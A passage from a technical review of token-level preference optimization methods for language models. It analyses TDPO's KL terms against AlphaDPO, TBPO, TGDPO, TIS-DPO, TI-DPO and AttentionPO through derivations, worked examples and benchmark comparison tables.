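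Accuracy here is ranking accuracy, based on the policy's raw probabilities. Yin and colleagues call it training accuracy, so it may measure how well each method fits its data rather than how well it handles new pairs. TDPO2 leads DPO by 4.3 points, the same direction as the original result. But SimPO, which has no KL term, leads DPO by 3.5 points, so a method can get most of this gain without one.

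The diversity result is much weaker than the original. TDPO2's entropy is only 0.02 higher than DPO's, and TDPO1's is slightly lower than DPO's. Zeng and colleagues reported a gap of 1.72 between TDPO2 and DPO. The absolute values can't be compared because the two papers probably define entropy differently. Yin and colleagues refer to the entropy of "the top 100 results", which could mean responses or tokens. TDPO2's entropy was 54% higher than DPO's in the original experiment and about 1% higher here. A change of units, such as from nats to bits, would not affect these percentages, so the difference must come from the definition of entropy or from the models themselves.

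One possible reason is that the training was gentler. Yin and colleagues trained for a single epoch with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the original. DPO may have lost little diversity under these conditions, so TDPO would have had little to preserve. The table doesn't include the SFT model's entropy, which would help to settle this.

### AlphaDPO's approximation

The lemma in *AlphaDPO* mentioned earlier replaces each sequential KL with the negative of the response's log-ratio, a number that DPO already computes. With ℓ(y) for the log-ratio, the KL difference becomes

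δ ≈ −βℓ(y_l) + βℓ(y_w) = u,

so TDPO1's margin, u − δ, would be zero for every pair and its gradient would vanish.

TDPO2 would still train the model because of its α and stop-gradient. Its margin would be (1 − α)u, with the gradient β∇ℓ(y_w) − (1 − α)β∇ℓ(y_l). At α = 0.5, this amounts to DPO with half the push on rejected responses. The exact TDPO2 barely weakens that push and mainly changes which tokens receive the probability taken from rejected responses, so the approximation would turn it into a different method.

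Wu and colleagues justify the approximation by assuming that the reference model has large errors, and say a uniform distribution can therefore replace it in the average. But a uniform average still covers every token in the vocabulary and does not reduce to the log-ratio of the tokens in the response. The appendix proof also contains two sign errors that cancel, so its last line agrees with the lemma.

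The earlier two-token example, in which the forward KL after a first token of a is 0.434, shows what the approximation loses.

| Second token | Log-ratio | Approximate KL | Score with exact KL | Score with approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.566 | −0.566 | +1 | 0 |
| b | −1.434 | +1.434 | −1 | 0 |

The approximate KL is correct on average, since −0.566 and 1.434 average to 0.434. But TDPO1 trains on the difference between the observed token's log-ratio and the average log-ratio, and this difference is zero if the observed token's log-ratio is also used as the estimate of the average.

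Estimating the KL from a freshly sampled token would avoid the cancellation but add noise. In this example, a single draw has a standard deviation of 1.0, more than twice the KL it estimates. The full-vocabulary sum gives TDPO a baseline that is independent of the observed token and has no sampling noise. A substitute that uses fewer computational resources still has to be independent of that token and limit the noise.

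AlphaDPO avoids the cancellation because it does not subtract the approximation from the DPO margin. Its loss is

L = −E[log σ(s − sg(γ + aM*))],

where s is SimPO's margin, the difference between the two responses' length-normalized log-probabilities times β, and γ is a fixed target. M* is the DPO margin rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data, and the weight *a* is between 0.01 and 0.2. The DPO margin thus sets a separate target for each pair. If the policy already separates a pair well relative to the reference model, the target rises and the pair keeps more weight in training.

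Removing the stop-gradient lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 58.7% to 2.7% for a Llama 3 model and from 32.3% to 27.2% for a Mistral model. A mismatch in scale may explain the collapse. The score s divides log-probabilities by response length, but M* as printed does not. With *a* = 0.2, a 300-token chosen response, and a DPO margin whose standard deviation is below 60, raising the response's log-probability raises the target faster than the score. Training without the stop-gradient would then lower the chosen response's probability.

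Wu and colleagues also replaced the DPO margin in AlphaDPO with TDPO's exact KL difference. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.9%, compared with 58.7% for AlphaDPO and 52.8% for TDPO. They conclude that token-level calculations are prone to error when the reference model is poor, but the 1.8-point gap with AlphaDPO could easily be due to chance on 805 questions. The experiment is also weak evidence about the KL term in TDPO itself, because AlphaDPO's stop-gradient prevents the KL difference from affecting the direction of the update. Wu and colleagues credit the 4.1-point gain over TDPO to length normalization, the fixed target and the rescaling, none of which improves the KL estimate.

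## A preference model for each token position

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO) replaces DPO's assumption that people judge whole responses, which SparsePO, FPO and AlphaDPO all keep. Truong Nguyen and colleagues presented the method in *TokenRatio* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They object that TDPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses and merely spreads its signal across positions. They argue that this only implies which next token is best after each prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far), and that the loss doesn't enforce that choice.

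The objection is about how training finds the policy. TBPO starts from TDPO's per-token objective, so both have the same target policy, and TDPO1 would also recover it from unlimited data. But TDPO1's loss depends only on a sum over positions, so a sum of 1 gives the same loss whether one token contributes all of it or every token contributes a little.

### One comparison at each position

TBPO compares the two tokens at position t, each following its own prefix:

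P(y_w^t preferred to y_l^t) = σ(S(s_t^w, y_w^t) − S(s_t^l, y_l^t)),

where S is a score for a token. One version, TBPO-A, uses the reference model's advantage as the score, and the other, TBPO-Q, uses its Q-function. Write ℓ_t(y) for the log-ratio of the token at position t and K_t(y) for the forward KL there. Substituting TDPO's formula for the advantage gives TBPO-A's margin at that position:

m_t = β[ℓ_t(y_w) + K_t(y_w)] − β[ℓ_t(y_l) + K_t(y_l)].

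This equals one position's contribution to TDPO1's margin. Nguyen and colleagues write the KL term as a weight, w_t = exp(K_t(y_l) − K_t(y_w)), that multiplies a ratio of token probabilities. TDPO1 sums the margins and applies one sigmoid to the total, whereas TBPO-A computes a loss at each position and averages the losses.

TBPO-Q's formula contains partition functions instead of KL terms, because Q_ref equals β times the log-ratio plus β log Z. Its weight is w_t = Z(s_t^l)/Z(s_t^w).

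### The ratio-matching loss

To fit the comparisons, TBPO adapts a family of losses that Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) developed for whole responses in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They represent a preference as the probability of the opposite choice divided by the probability of the recorded one. Under a Bradley-Terry model with margin m, this ratio is R = e^(−m). Training reduces the Bregman divergence between the model's ratio and the ratio in the data, where the divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Each convex function gives a different loss, and one of them gives log(1 + R), the DPO loss.

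TBPO uses another member of the family. With the settings in *TokenRatio*, and leaving out a constant, the loss for a pair is

L_TBPO = (1/T) Σ_t (e^(−m_t) − m_t) / 4,

where T is the length of the shorter response. Each position's gradient has a weight of (1 + e^(−m_t))/4. This is 0.5 at the start of training, as in DPO. At a margin of 3 it is 0.26, compared with 0.047 for DPO, and it never falls below 0.25. TDPO's KL terms fade once the model fits a pair, but TBPO's updates never fade in this way. For a pair with only one label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margins grow.

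### Should every chosen token win?

People labeled whole responses, so TBPO has to derive every token comparison from a single label. Its loss treats the chosen response's token as better at every position. Suppose the chosen response is "Paris is the capital" and the rejected one is "Sure! Paris is the capital". If each word is a token, the loss treats "the" as better than "is" at position 3, although neither is better, because each is the obvious next word in its own context.

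In a variant of the two-token example with β = 1, responses that start with a have a reward of 2, those that start with b have a reward of 0, and the second token makes no difference. People prefer a response starting with a to one starting with b 88% of the time. At the second position no token has an advantage, so TBPO-A's preference model predicts 50%, but the recorded label still favors the second token of the response starting with a 88% of the time. TBPO-Q predicts 88% at both positions, provided the whole reward is given at the last token, because its score includes the difference in expected reward from the first token. A label for the whole response therefore fits TBPO-Q's model better than TBPO-A's.

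Most long prefixes occur only once in a dataset, so the loss raises the probability of whichever token follows. With enough data, the effects on different second tokens would partly cancel. DPO also raises the probability of every chosen token, but this effect weakens once the total margin is large, even if a few tokens supply all of it. TBPO keeps raising them at each position. The importance weights in *TIS-DPO* reflect the opposite premise, that some tokens matter more than others.

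To get from tokens to responses, the derivation assumes that a response's probability of winning is the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. A response with a 90% chance at each of 200 positions would then win less than once in a billion comparisons. In the original two-token example, the response aa has a 50% chance against ba at the first position and 73% at the second. The product is 37%, although people prefer aa 73% of the time. The same formula gives ba 13%. The remaining half of the probability goes to outcomes where each response wins at one position, which the data do not contain.

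Without the split verdicts, aa wins 0.37/(0.37 + 0.13) = 73% of the remaining cases, which is correct. More generally, for responses of equal length, the chosen one wins with probability σ(Σ_t m_t) given that one response wins at every position, which is TDPO1's preference model. The product assumption, combined with the fact that each pair has a single winner, therefore leads back to TDPO1's loss.

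Nguyen and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They say that TBPO creates a series of comparisons that depend on the growing prefix, rather than copying the label to each token as a hard verdict. They add that w_t prevents a single token from being credited with a lead that the prefix has already built up. The first reply doesn't change the fact that the same response wins at every position in the loss, and DPO's token probabilities also depend on the prefix. The second reply works for TBPO-Q but not for TBPO-A, whose weight in the variant above is 1. Nguyen and colleagues also call TBPO a "surrogate" and accept that better local decisions may not always be sufficient.

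The comparison stops at the end of the shorter response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the last 200 tokens of the chosen response don't enter the loss, even if they contain what made it better. However, the cut-off and the averaging remove the sums that make DPO and TDPO sensitive to length.

### Estimating the weights

Neither version of TBPO computes the KL over the full vocabulary. TBPO-Q adds a small network that predicts log Z from the policy's last hidden vector. Gradients from this network do not reach the rest of the model. *TokenRatio* gives no separate training target for the network, so the preference loss presumably trains it. The network could then lower the loss by learning to recognize prefixes of chosen responses.

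TBPO-A estimates each KL from one token using K3, an estimator that Schulman (2020) described in *Approximating KL Divergence*. If r is the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference model's, the estimate is

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

The last term, −log r, is the usual estimate of the KL, but it is noisy and can be negative. Adding r − 1, which averages zero over tokens sampled from the reference model, keeps the mean correct and makes every value nonnegative. It also reduces the noise. In Schulman's test with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation fell from 20 to 1.4 times the true value.

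K3 is unbiased for the forward KL only if the tokens come from the reference model. Amos (2026) shows in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the gradient is then unbiased too. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result estimates neither direction of KL on tokens from any other source. Even if the reference model wrote the responses in a preference dataset, sorting them into chosen and rejected would make each group unrepresentative of the model's usual output.

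Nguyen and colleagues define the estimate for a token drawn from the reference model, which would require a new draw at every prefix. They do not say whether training makes these draws or reuses the token already in the response. Reusing it would change the method, because the logarithms cancel:

ℓ_t + K3 = log r + r − 1 − log r = r − 1.

The margin at each position would then be β(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the values of r for the chosen and rejected tokens. Since r_l starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, lowering the rejected token's probability could add at most β to the margin. If gradients pass through the estimate, the gradient on that token's log-probability is also proportional to r_l, so it is a tenth as strong once the token is ten times less probable. This would limit drift on rejected responses much more than TDPO2 does at its default settings, but it would not be a KL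 constraint.

The estimates could also be far off. In the earlier gradient example, the exact forward KL is 0.092 nats at the chosen position and 0.329 at the rejected one. The K3 estimates computed from the response's own tokens are 0.307 and 0.958, about three times the exact values.

Sampling did not save time compared with TDPO. On the same four GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29 minutes, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52 minutes. Because of its KL terms, training with TDPO took about a third longer than with DPO.

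### Benchmark averages

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch on versions of UltraFeedback. DPO, TDPO and TBPO all used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, along with the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. BPO is Kim and colleagues' method for whole responses. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which version of TDPO they ran.

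| Method | Mistral: average | Mistral: GSM8K | Llama: average | Llama: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 32.90 | 65.72 | 73.22 |
| TBPO with w_t = 1 | – | – | 68.37 | 76.23 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
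| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 |

TBPO has the highest average on both models, leading DPO by about 1.5 points on Mistral and more than 4 on Llama. The standard errors reported for the six tests imply a standard error of just under 0.5 points for each average. These errors account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

On Llama, TDPO beats DPO on all six tests, by an average of 1.7 points. On Mistral, it trails by an average of 0.9 points, but it would be slightly ahead without GSM8K.

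TBPO changes both the preference model and the shape of the loss, so either could explain its lead. BPO uses the same family of losses on whole responses and scored below DPO on both models, so a new loss shape is not enough by itself. However, Nguyen and colleagues had to write their own version of BPO, and the loss could act differently on single tokens. Training TBPO with DPO's logistic loss at each position would separate the two changes.

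They also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the Llama pairs. TBPO's averages fell by about 2.9 points, to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A, slightly below TDPO's score with clean labels. They did not train the other methods on the noisy data, so it is unclear how TBPO's sensitivity to wrong labels compares with that of the other methods.

### Removing the weight

With w_t = 1, which leaves out the correction for the difference between prefixes, TBPO scored 68.37 on Llama. Adding the correction raised this by 2.0 points in TBPO-Q and 2.1 in TBPO-A, with gains on all six tests. The uncorrected version still beat DPO by 2.1 points and was about level with TDPO, so per-position comparisons without a KL term did about as well as TDPO's whole-response comparisons with one.

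TBPO-Q has no KL term but gains almost as much as TBPO-A, so TBPO-A's gain may not come from its forward KL difference. TBPO-Q's baseline passes no gradient to the policy, so it cannot directly restrain divergence. It can change how much weight a position gets, but not the direction of the update there. For example, if the baseline already scores the chosen prefix as better, the margin is larger and the weight moves from 0.5 toward 0.25. Training then concentrates on positions where the responses have not yet separated.

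TBPO-Q and TBPO-A do not always estimate the same correction, although Nguyen and colleagues explain the near-tie by saying that they do. Since β log Z(s) equals V_ref(s) plus β times the forward KL, TBPO-Q's weight also contains the difference in value between the two prefixes. In the variant where the first token decides the reward, TBPO-A's weight at the second position is 1, but TBPO-Q's is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 when the chosen response starts with a. The ablation therefore supports some correction that depends on the prefix, but it doesn't show that the correction has to be a KL. It covers one model with one run per version, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure divergence from the reference model.

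### Judged answers

On MT-Bench, language models judged TBPO-Q's answers against those of other methods. The table shows TBPO-Q's win rate against each method in percent, with 160 comparisons per method.

| Opponent | Llama 3 70B as judge | Mistral-Large as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.4 | 76.9 |
| TDPO | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| TIS-DPO | 70.0 | 71.9 |

TBPO-Q's lead over TDPO is too large to be sampling error. TDPO was the strongest of TBPO-Q's opponents, which is indirect evidence that it did better than DPO here. The two judges agreed on 71% of individual comparisons but ranked the opponents in the same order.

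For dialogue, two judges compared the Llama models' answers to 200 Anthropic prompts with the dataset's preferred answers. The two TBPO versions had the highest length-controlled win rates and gave shorter answers than the other methods. Before length control, TBPO won 95% to 98% of the time, TDPO about 90%, and DPO 86% to 88%. The dataset's answers were easy to beat, since the SFT model won 87% of the time with one judge and 91% with the other. With 200 prompts, TDPO's lead of three or four points over DPO could be due to chance.

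TBPO also had the highest length-controlled win rates on summaries of Reddit posts, although its preference training did not use that dataset. Its outputs were again shorter, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to better decisions early in a response. Averaging over positions is another possible cause, because it removes the extra influence that long responses have in DPO.

### Diversity

To measure diversity, Nguyen and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 100 UltraFeedback prompts. DPO, TDPO and BPO had lower predictive entropy and higher self-BLEU than TBPO, so their responses were more alike. TIS-DPO was the least varied on both measures. TBPO also had high distinct-1 scores, but this measure favors short texts. The SFT model's low distinct-1 score may partly reflect length, since it gave the longest answers in the dialogue test.

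A different loss can increase diversity without a KL term. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues, the same model and dataset that Zeng and colleagues used. DPO lowered predictive entropy from the SFT model's 3.51 to 2.80. Their best loss raised it to 3.01 and increased the win rate against the chosen responses from 48.5% to 57.0%. An unscaled version of the loss that TBPO uses gave an entropy of 2.90 with no change in the win rate. The shape of TBPO's loss may therefore contribute to its diversity, but BPO was close to DPO in the newer comparison, which suggests that the loss shape is not the main cause.

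For TDPO, the comparison with the SFT model matters most, because Yin and colleagues' entropy results lacked one. Nguyen and colleagues used the same learning rate as Yin and colleagues, and DPO's responses became less varied than the SFT model's, so TDPO had room to preserve more diversity. But the diversity of TDPO's responses fell in the same range as DPO's. Nguyen and colleagues created neither method, so they had little stake in the comparison.

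## Results where TDPO serves as a comparison method

Several papers that propose other token-level methods train TDPO as a baseline. They use newer and mostly larger models than the original experiments did, and they score TDPO and DPO on the same tests.

### TGDPO: almost no difference

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO margin by a weight that depends on a previously trained DPO model. A chosen token gets more weight if that model made it more probable, and a rejected token gets more weight if that model made it less probable. Like TDPO, the method starts from a per-token objective and has a partition function at every position. TDPO turns these partition functions into forward KL terms, but TGDPO drops them. The paper's justification is that the sigmoid is an increasing function, so adding a quantity that does not depend on the policy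 cannot change which policy is best. This is true for a single pair, but the loss averages over many pairs, and the dropped quantity affects how much each pair counts.

For four of the five comparisons, the starting model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and worst. The fifth comparison used UltraFeedback's own pairs. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Each cell below gives DPO's score first and TDPO's second. Scores are win rates in percent, except in the last column, where they are out of 10.

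| Starting model and preferences | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 / 40.7 | 30.4 / 30.2 | 37.5 / 39.0 | 8.0 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.3 | 36.2 / 36.7 | 46.3 / 42.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 23.1 | 29.4 / 30.0 | 7.9 / 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.5 | 26.4 / 27.0 | 43.1 / 40.0 | 8.0 / 8.0 |
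| Llama 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 9.9 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 11.7 | 19.5 / 15.7 | 7.8 / 7.5 |

The two methods differ by at most 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and the AlpacaEval 2 gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap on MT-Bench, 3.8 points, equals about six of 160 answers.

The closeness may partly result from the choice of settings. Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings for DPO and reused them for TDPO, adding a "KL-penalty scale of 0.01". Their appendix prints the TDPO1 loss, which has no such setting. If the scale is TDPO2's α, it is a fiftieth of the default and the KL terms have almost no effect. In the earlier three-token example, the update for the rejected position would be (0.848, −0.948, 0.10), compared with DPO's (0.85, −0.95, 0.10). If the scale instead replaces the product αβ, α is effectively 1 in the first two rows, where β is 0.01, and 0.1 in the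 other three, where β is 0.1. Only the first two rows would then test a substantial KL term.

Another experiment in the paper would have been a better test of TDPO, but it covered only DPO, SimPO and TGDPO. When Zhu and colleagues trained DPO on the PairRM data until its loss converged, its win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.4% to 17.9% on Arena-Hard. The starting model scored 30.6% and 21.4%, so training to convergence wiped out DPO's gains. TDPO's KL terms might help here, although they fade as the margins grow.

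### TIS-DPO: small gains, and one doubtful set of scores

*TIS-DPO* estimates each token's importance from two extra models, one biased toward good responses and the other toward bad ones. As the ratio of the first model's probability for a token to the second's increases, the token's weight rises if it is in a chosen response and falls if it is in a rejected one. The most effective version trains both models with DPO, one on the normal data and the other with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

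The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on the Anthropic dialogues and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, measured the share of safe answers to harmful requests. Two other models scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness. Each cell again gives DPO first and TDPO second, and the last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred TDPO's answer to DPO's.

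| Model and training data | Safe answers (%) | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MT-Bench score | TDPO's win rate over DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4 / 75.9 | 5.6 / 4.6 | 7.9 / 8.0 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic | 56.7 / 55.9 | 6.3 / 5.6 | 8.4 / 8.0 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 51.1 |
| Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2 / 82.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 4.4 / 4.5 | 51.1 |
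| Mistral 7B, Anthropic | 63.3 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 5.3 | 8.6 / 8.8 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | – | – | 6.6 / 6.7 | 51.8 |

TDPO does slightly better than DPO on most measures, but the Llama 2 figures are doubtful. TDPO's eight scores other than win rates are identical there to those of the version of TIS-DPO that gets its two models by prompting. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match on all eight, so one set of scores is probably a copying error.

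The gains are also small compared with those longer training can produce. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training Llama 2 with DPO for three epochs instead of one raised its share of safe answers by 5.4 percentage points, while TDPO raised it by 1.5.

TIS-DPO's loss applies token weights to both the log-ratios and a sequential KL difference, and the paper describes it as a weighted TDPO. Removing the KL difference lowered the share of safe answers only from 96.7% to 95.3%. Keeping it but setting all the weights to 1 lowered the share to 74.9%, about the same as DPO's 74.4%. So nearly all of the method's advantage over DPO comes from the token weights. *TIS-DPO* likens the small effect of its KL difference to that of δ in TDPO1, which it describes as speeding up training slightly without changing the final result. But the KL difference in TIS-DPO's printed formula has the opposite sign to TDPO1's, as it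 does in SparsePO, so the ablation doesn't directly test TDPO's KL terms.

### TI-DPO: slightly below DPO

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe TI-DPO, the method behind gracefulning's code, in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*. TI-DPO weights each token by combining its influence on the model's final prediction with a bell curve that favors the middle of the response. A second loss pulls the model's own generated answers toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

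Two of TDPO's creators worked on this paper, yet TDPO scores below DPO on all three models tested. Averaged over six tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding, truthfulness and instruction following, TDPO scores 61.2 to DPO's 61.5 on Llama 3.2 3B, 65.8 to 66.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 43.9 to 44.8 on Mistral 7B. Most individual scores are whole or half numbers, so the 0.3-point gap on Llama 3.2 3B is about the size of the rounding. The paper names the test benchmarks but not the preference data used for training.

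The printed TI-DPO loss contains no KL term, but the settings include a "TDPO KL Weight" of 0.5 and the released code builds on TDPO2, so training may have included one. A sensitivity test varied α, which appears to be this weight, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average of two benchmarks stayed between 73.7 and 74.4. If so, the strength of the KL term made little difference to these scores. However, the paper also uses α for the margin in the second loss, so the test might have varied that instead.

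### AttentionPO: far below DPO

The largest gaps appear in the newest of these papers, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). Their method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to choose the better of two responses, then weights each token in the DPO margin by how much attention that token received when the model answered. They trained an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's own pairs and the Instruct version on its own answers ranked by PairRM. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

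| Model | Method | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Starting model | 4.63 | 9.20 | 9.92 | 5.47 |
| SFT | DPO | 17.70 | 22.88 | 38.54 | 6.54 |
| SFT | TDPO | 6.18 | 11.96 | 12.09 | 5.68 |
| SFT | TI-DPO | 4.77 | 9.94 | 10.14 | 5.29 |
| Instruct | Starting model | 32.60 | 33.60 | 37.57 | 6.78 |
| Instruct | DPO | 44.72 | 49.02 | 53.98 | 6.73 |
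| Instruct | TDPO | 37.34 | 37.74 | 41.00 | 6.64 |
| Instruct | TI-DPO | 34.57 | 35.41 | 38.73 | 6.80 |

TDPO stays close to the starting model, especially when that is the SFT model. Its win-rate gains are 8% to 39% of DPO's. The policy seems to have barely trained, rather than to have learned the wrong thing. The settings are a likely cause. Huang and colleagues used DPO settings that earlier researchers had found by a separate search, but three methods, including TDPO and TI-DPO, had no such settings.

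Zhu and colleagues trained the same Instruct model on the same kind of data, and DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 41.7% at β = 0.01 to 34.8% at β = 0.1. At the worse setting, DPO kept 38% of its improvement over the starting model, close to the 39% that TDPO achieves on the same measure in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A poor choice of β could therefore produce a gap of this size even if the KL terms had no effect, though this does not prove that β caused TDPO's low scores.

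### The differences side by side

The table shows TDPO's score minus DPO's, so a positive number favors TDPO. The AlpacaEval figures are without length control.

| Paper | Model and training data | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | MT-Bench win rate +1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 | MT-Bench win rate −3.8 |
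| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | MT-Bench win rate +0.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B Instruct, ArmoRM | +0.7 | +0.6 | 0.0 | MT-Bench win rate −3.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.5 | −0.3 | MT-Bench win rate −3.8 |
| *TIS-DPO* | Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | – | – | 0.0 | Safe answers +1.5 |
| *TIS-DPO* | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic | – | – | −0.1 | Safe answers −0.8 |
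| *TIS-DPO* | Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | – | – | +0.1 | Safe answers +1.1 |
| *TIS-DPO* | Mistral 7B, Anthropic | – | – | 0.0 | Safe answers +1.5 |
| *TIS-DPO* | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | – | +0.1 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, data not named | – | – | – | Six-test average −0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, data not named | – | – | – | Six-test average −1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, data not named | – | – | – | Six-test average −0.9 |
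| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | −11.5 | −26.5 | −0.9 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval −10.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | −7.4 | −13.0 | −0.1 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval −11.3 |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because even scores with the same name are on different scales. The untrained Llama 3 8B Instruct model has an Arena-Hard win rate of 21.4% in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 37.6% in Huang and colleagues', which used a different judge.

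The best predictor of whether TDPO beats DPO is which group ran the comparison, which suggests that training settings and evaluation matter more than the KL terms. Neither model size nor dataset explains the difference. All of these models have between two and eight billion parameters, and TDPO's largest lead and largest deficit on AlpacaEval both came from 8B models trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs. Model family doesn't explain it either, since TDPO leads DPO on Mistral in *TIS-DPO* but trails it in Yang and colleagues' tests. TBPO's creators also found TDPO behind on Mistral but ahead on Llama.

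The results hint at a pattern on only one metric, the instruction-following test IFEval. TDPO trails DPO there by 1 to 2 points on all three of Yang and colleagues' models, and both versions of TDPO also trailed in SparsePO's dialogue experiment. Most of the gaps are small, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the pattern before trying to explain it.

### How much a baseline score can show

A baseline score shows how TDPO performs at the settings chosen for it, which may be far from its best performance. Researchers often copy those settings from the original paper. *TokenRatio* took its TDPO settings from the official paper or code unless it stated otherwise, and Yang and colleagues list the original α and β. But Zeng and colleagues chose those values for much smaller models, and a β that works well for one model and dataset can work poorly for another.

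Authors also have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. TI-DPO's results vary widely depending on who runs it. It beats DPO by an average of 4.6 points in its creators' tests, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments it trails DPO by more than 12 points on AlpacaEval with the SFT model and barely improves on its starting model.

It is often unclear which of the two TDPO losses a paper used. *TIS-DPO* labels its baseline only "TDPO", as do Huang and colleagues in their results. Yang and colleagues use a KL weight of 0.5, which suggests TDPO2. Zhu and colleagues print one loss but list a setting that belongs to the other.

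Judges that favor long answers add further uncertainty. In Huang and colleagues' results for the Instruct model, TDPO's deficit on AlpacaEval is 7.4 points without length correction and 11.3 points with it. That difference of about 4 points is larger than any AlpacaEval difference between methods in Zhu and colleagues' results, which are not corrected for length. The tables also give only one score per method and don't show how much it would vary across training runs.

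These comparisons give little evidence about diversity, the other half of TDPO's claimed trade-off. None of the four reports how varied TDPO's answers are or how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Yang and colleagues measured self-BLEU for DPO (34.2%) and TI-DPO (30.1%), but not for TDPO.
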